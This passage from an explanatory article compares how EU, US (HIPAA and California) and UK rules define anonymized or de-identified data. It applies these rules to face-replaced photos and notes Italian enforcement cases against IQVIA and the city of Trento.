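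The member states have since rejected the new definition. On 21 October 2026 they agreed on a negotiating position in the Council of the EU, which announced it as a simplification of the rules in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position would keep the existing definition of personal data and add text on pseudonymization, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. This is only the Council's position for its negotiations with the European Parliament and the Commission. The Brussels Times describes the same position in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

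### Rules in the United States and the United Kingdom

Other countries define anonymity differently, but the consequence for whoever holds the data is the same. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining de-identification* that the purpose of de-identification is "legal rather than technical".

HIPAA, the US law on health information, offers healthcare providers two ways to de-identify data. Under the Safe Harbor method, they must remove 18 kinds of identifier, including "full-face photographs and any comparable images". They must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. Under the Expert Determination method, a qualified expert must find that the risk of an expected recipient identifying the patient is very small, and document the reasons.

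Face replacement may not satisfy Safe Harbor. The altered photo no longer shows the patient's real face, but it could count as a "comparable image" if it keeps her expression and much of her facial geometry. Safe Harbor's list of identifiers also includes other unique identifying characteristics, which could cover a scar or a tattoo. A clinic that wanted to share such photos would have a stronger legal case with an expert's assessment, and the expert would have to answer much the same questions about matching as in Europe.

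The UK's Information Commissioner's Office uses a "motivated intruder" test. The intruder is a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone in the data but starts without prior knowledge. They can search the internet, consult public records and ask people questions, but they have no specialist skills such as hacking and do not commit crimes.

In practice, the clinic could hand the altered photo to someone who has never met the patient and see how much they can find out with ordinary tools. These tools now include vision-language models, which may let an intruder without special training work out where a photo was taken. But this test would miss two of the clinic's main risks, because the standard intruder would not recognize the jacket, as a neighbour might, or train a recognition model on the anonymizer's output.

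California's consumer privacy law relies more on promises than the EDPB does. It treats information as de-identified if a business cannot reasonably use it to infer information about a particular consumer or link it to one. The business must also take reasonable measures to prevent such a link, publicly commit not to re-identify anyone, and bind recipients by contract. A shop that replaces its customers' faces would have to make these promises to meet the legal definition. In the EU, they could only support technical measures and would not help if the images themselves still identified people.

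### Enforcement

Hennis (2026) reports in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* that Italy fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over supposedly anonymized data. The case shows that calling health data anonymous does not protect a company from the GDPR, but it offers little guidance on how much of a photo an organization has to change to make it anonymous.

An earlier Italian case did involve recordings of people. In January 2024 the country's data protection authority fined the city of Trento €50,000 over EU-funded research projects, one of which used street cameras and microphones to detect dangerous situations. The city said it anonymized the recordings promptly, but the authority found the techniques insufficient and ordered the city to delete the data. It also found that the city had no adequate legal basis for the projects, so the fine does not show what the penalty for inadequate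 anonymization alone would be.
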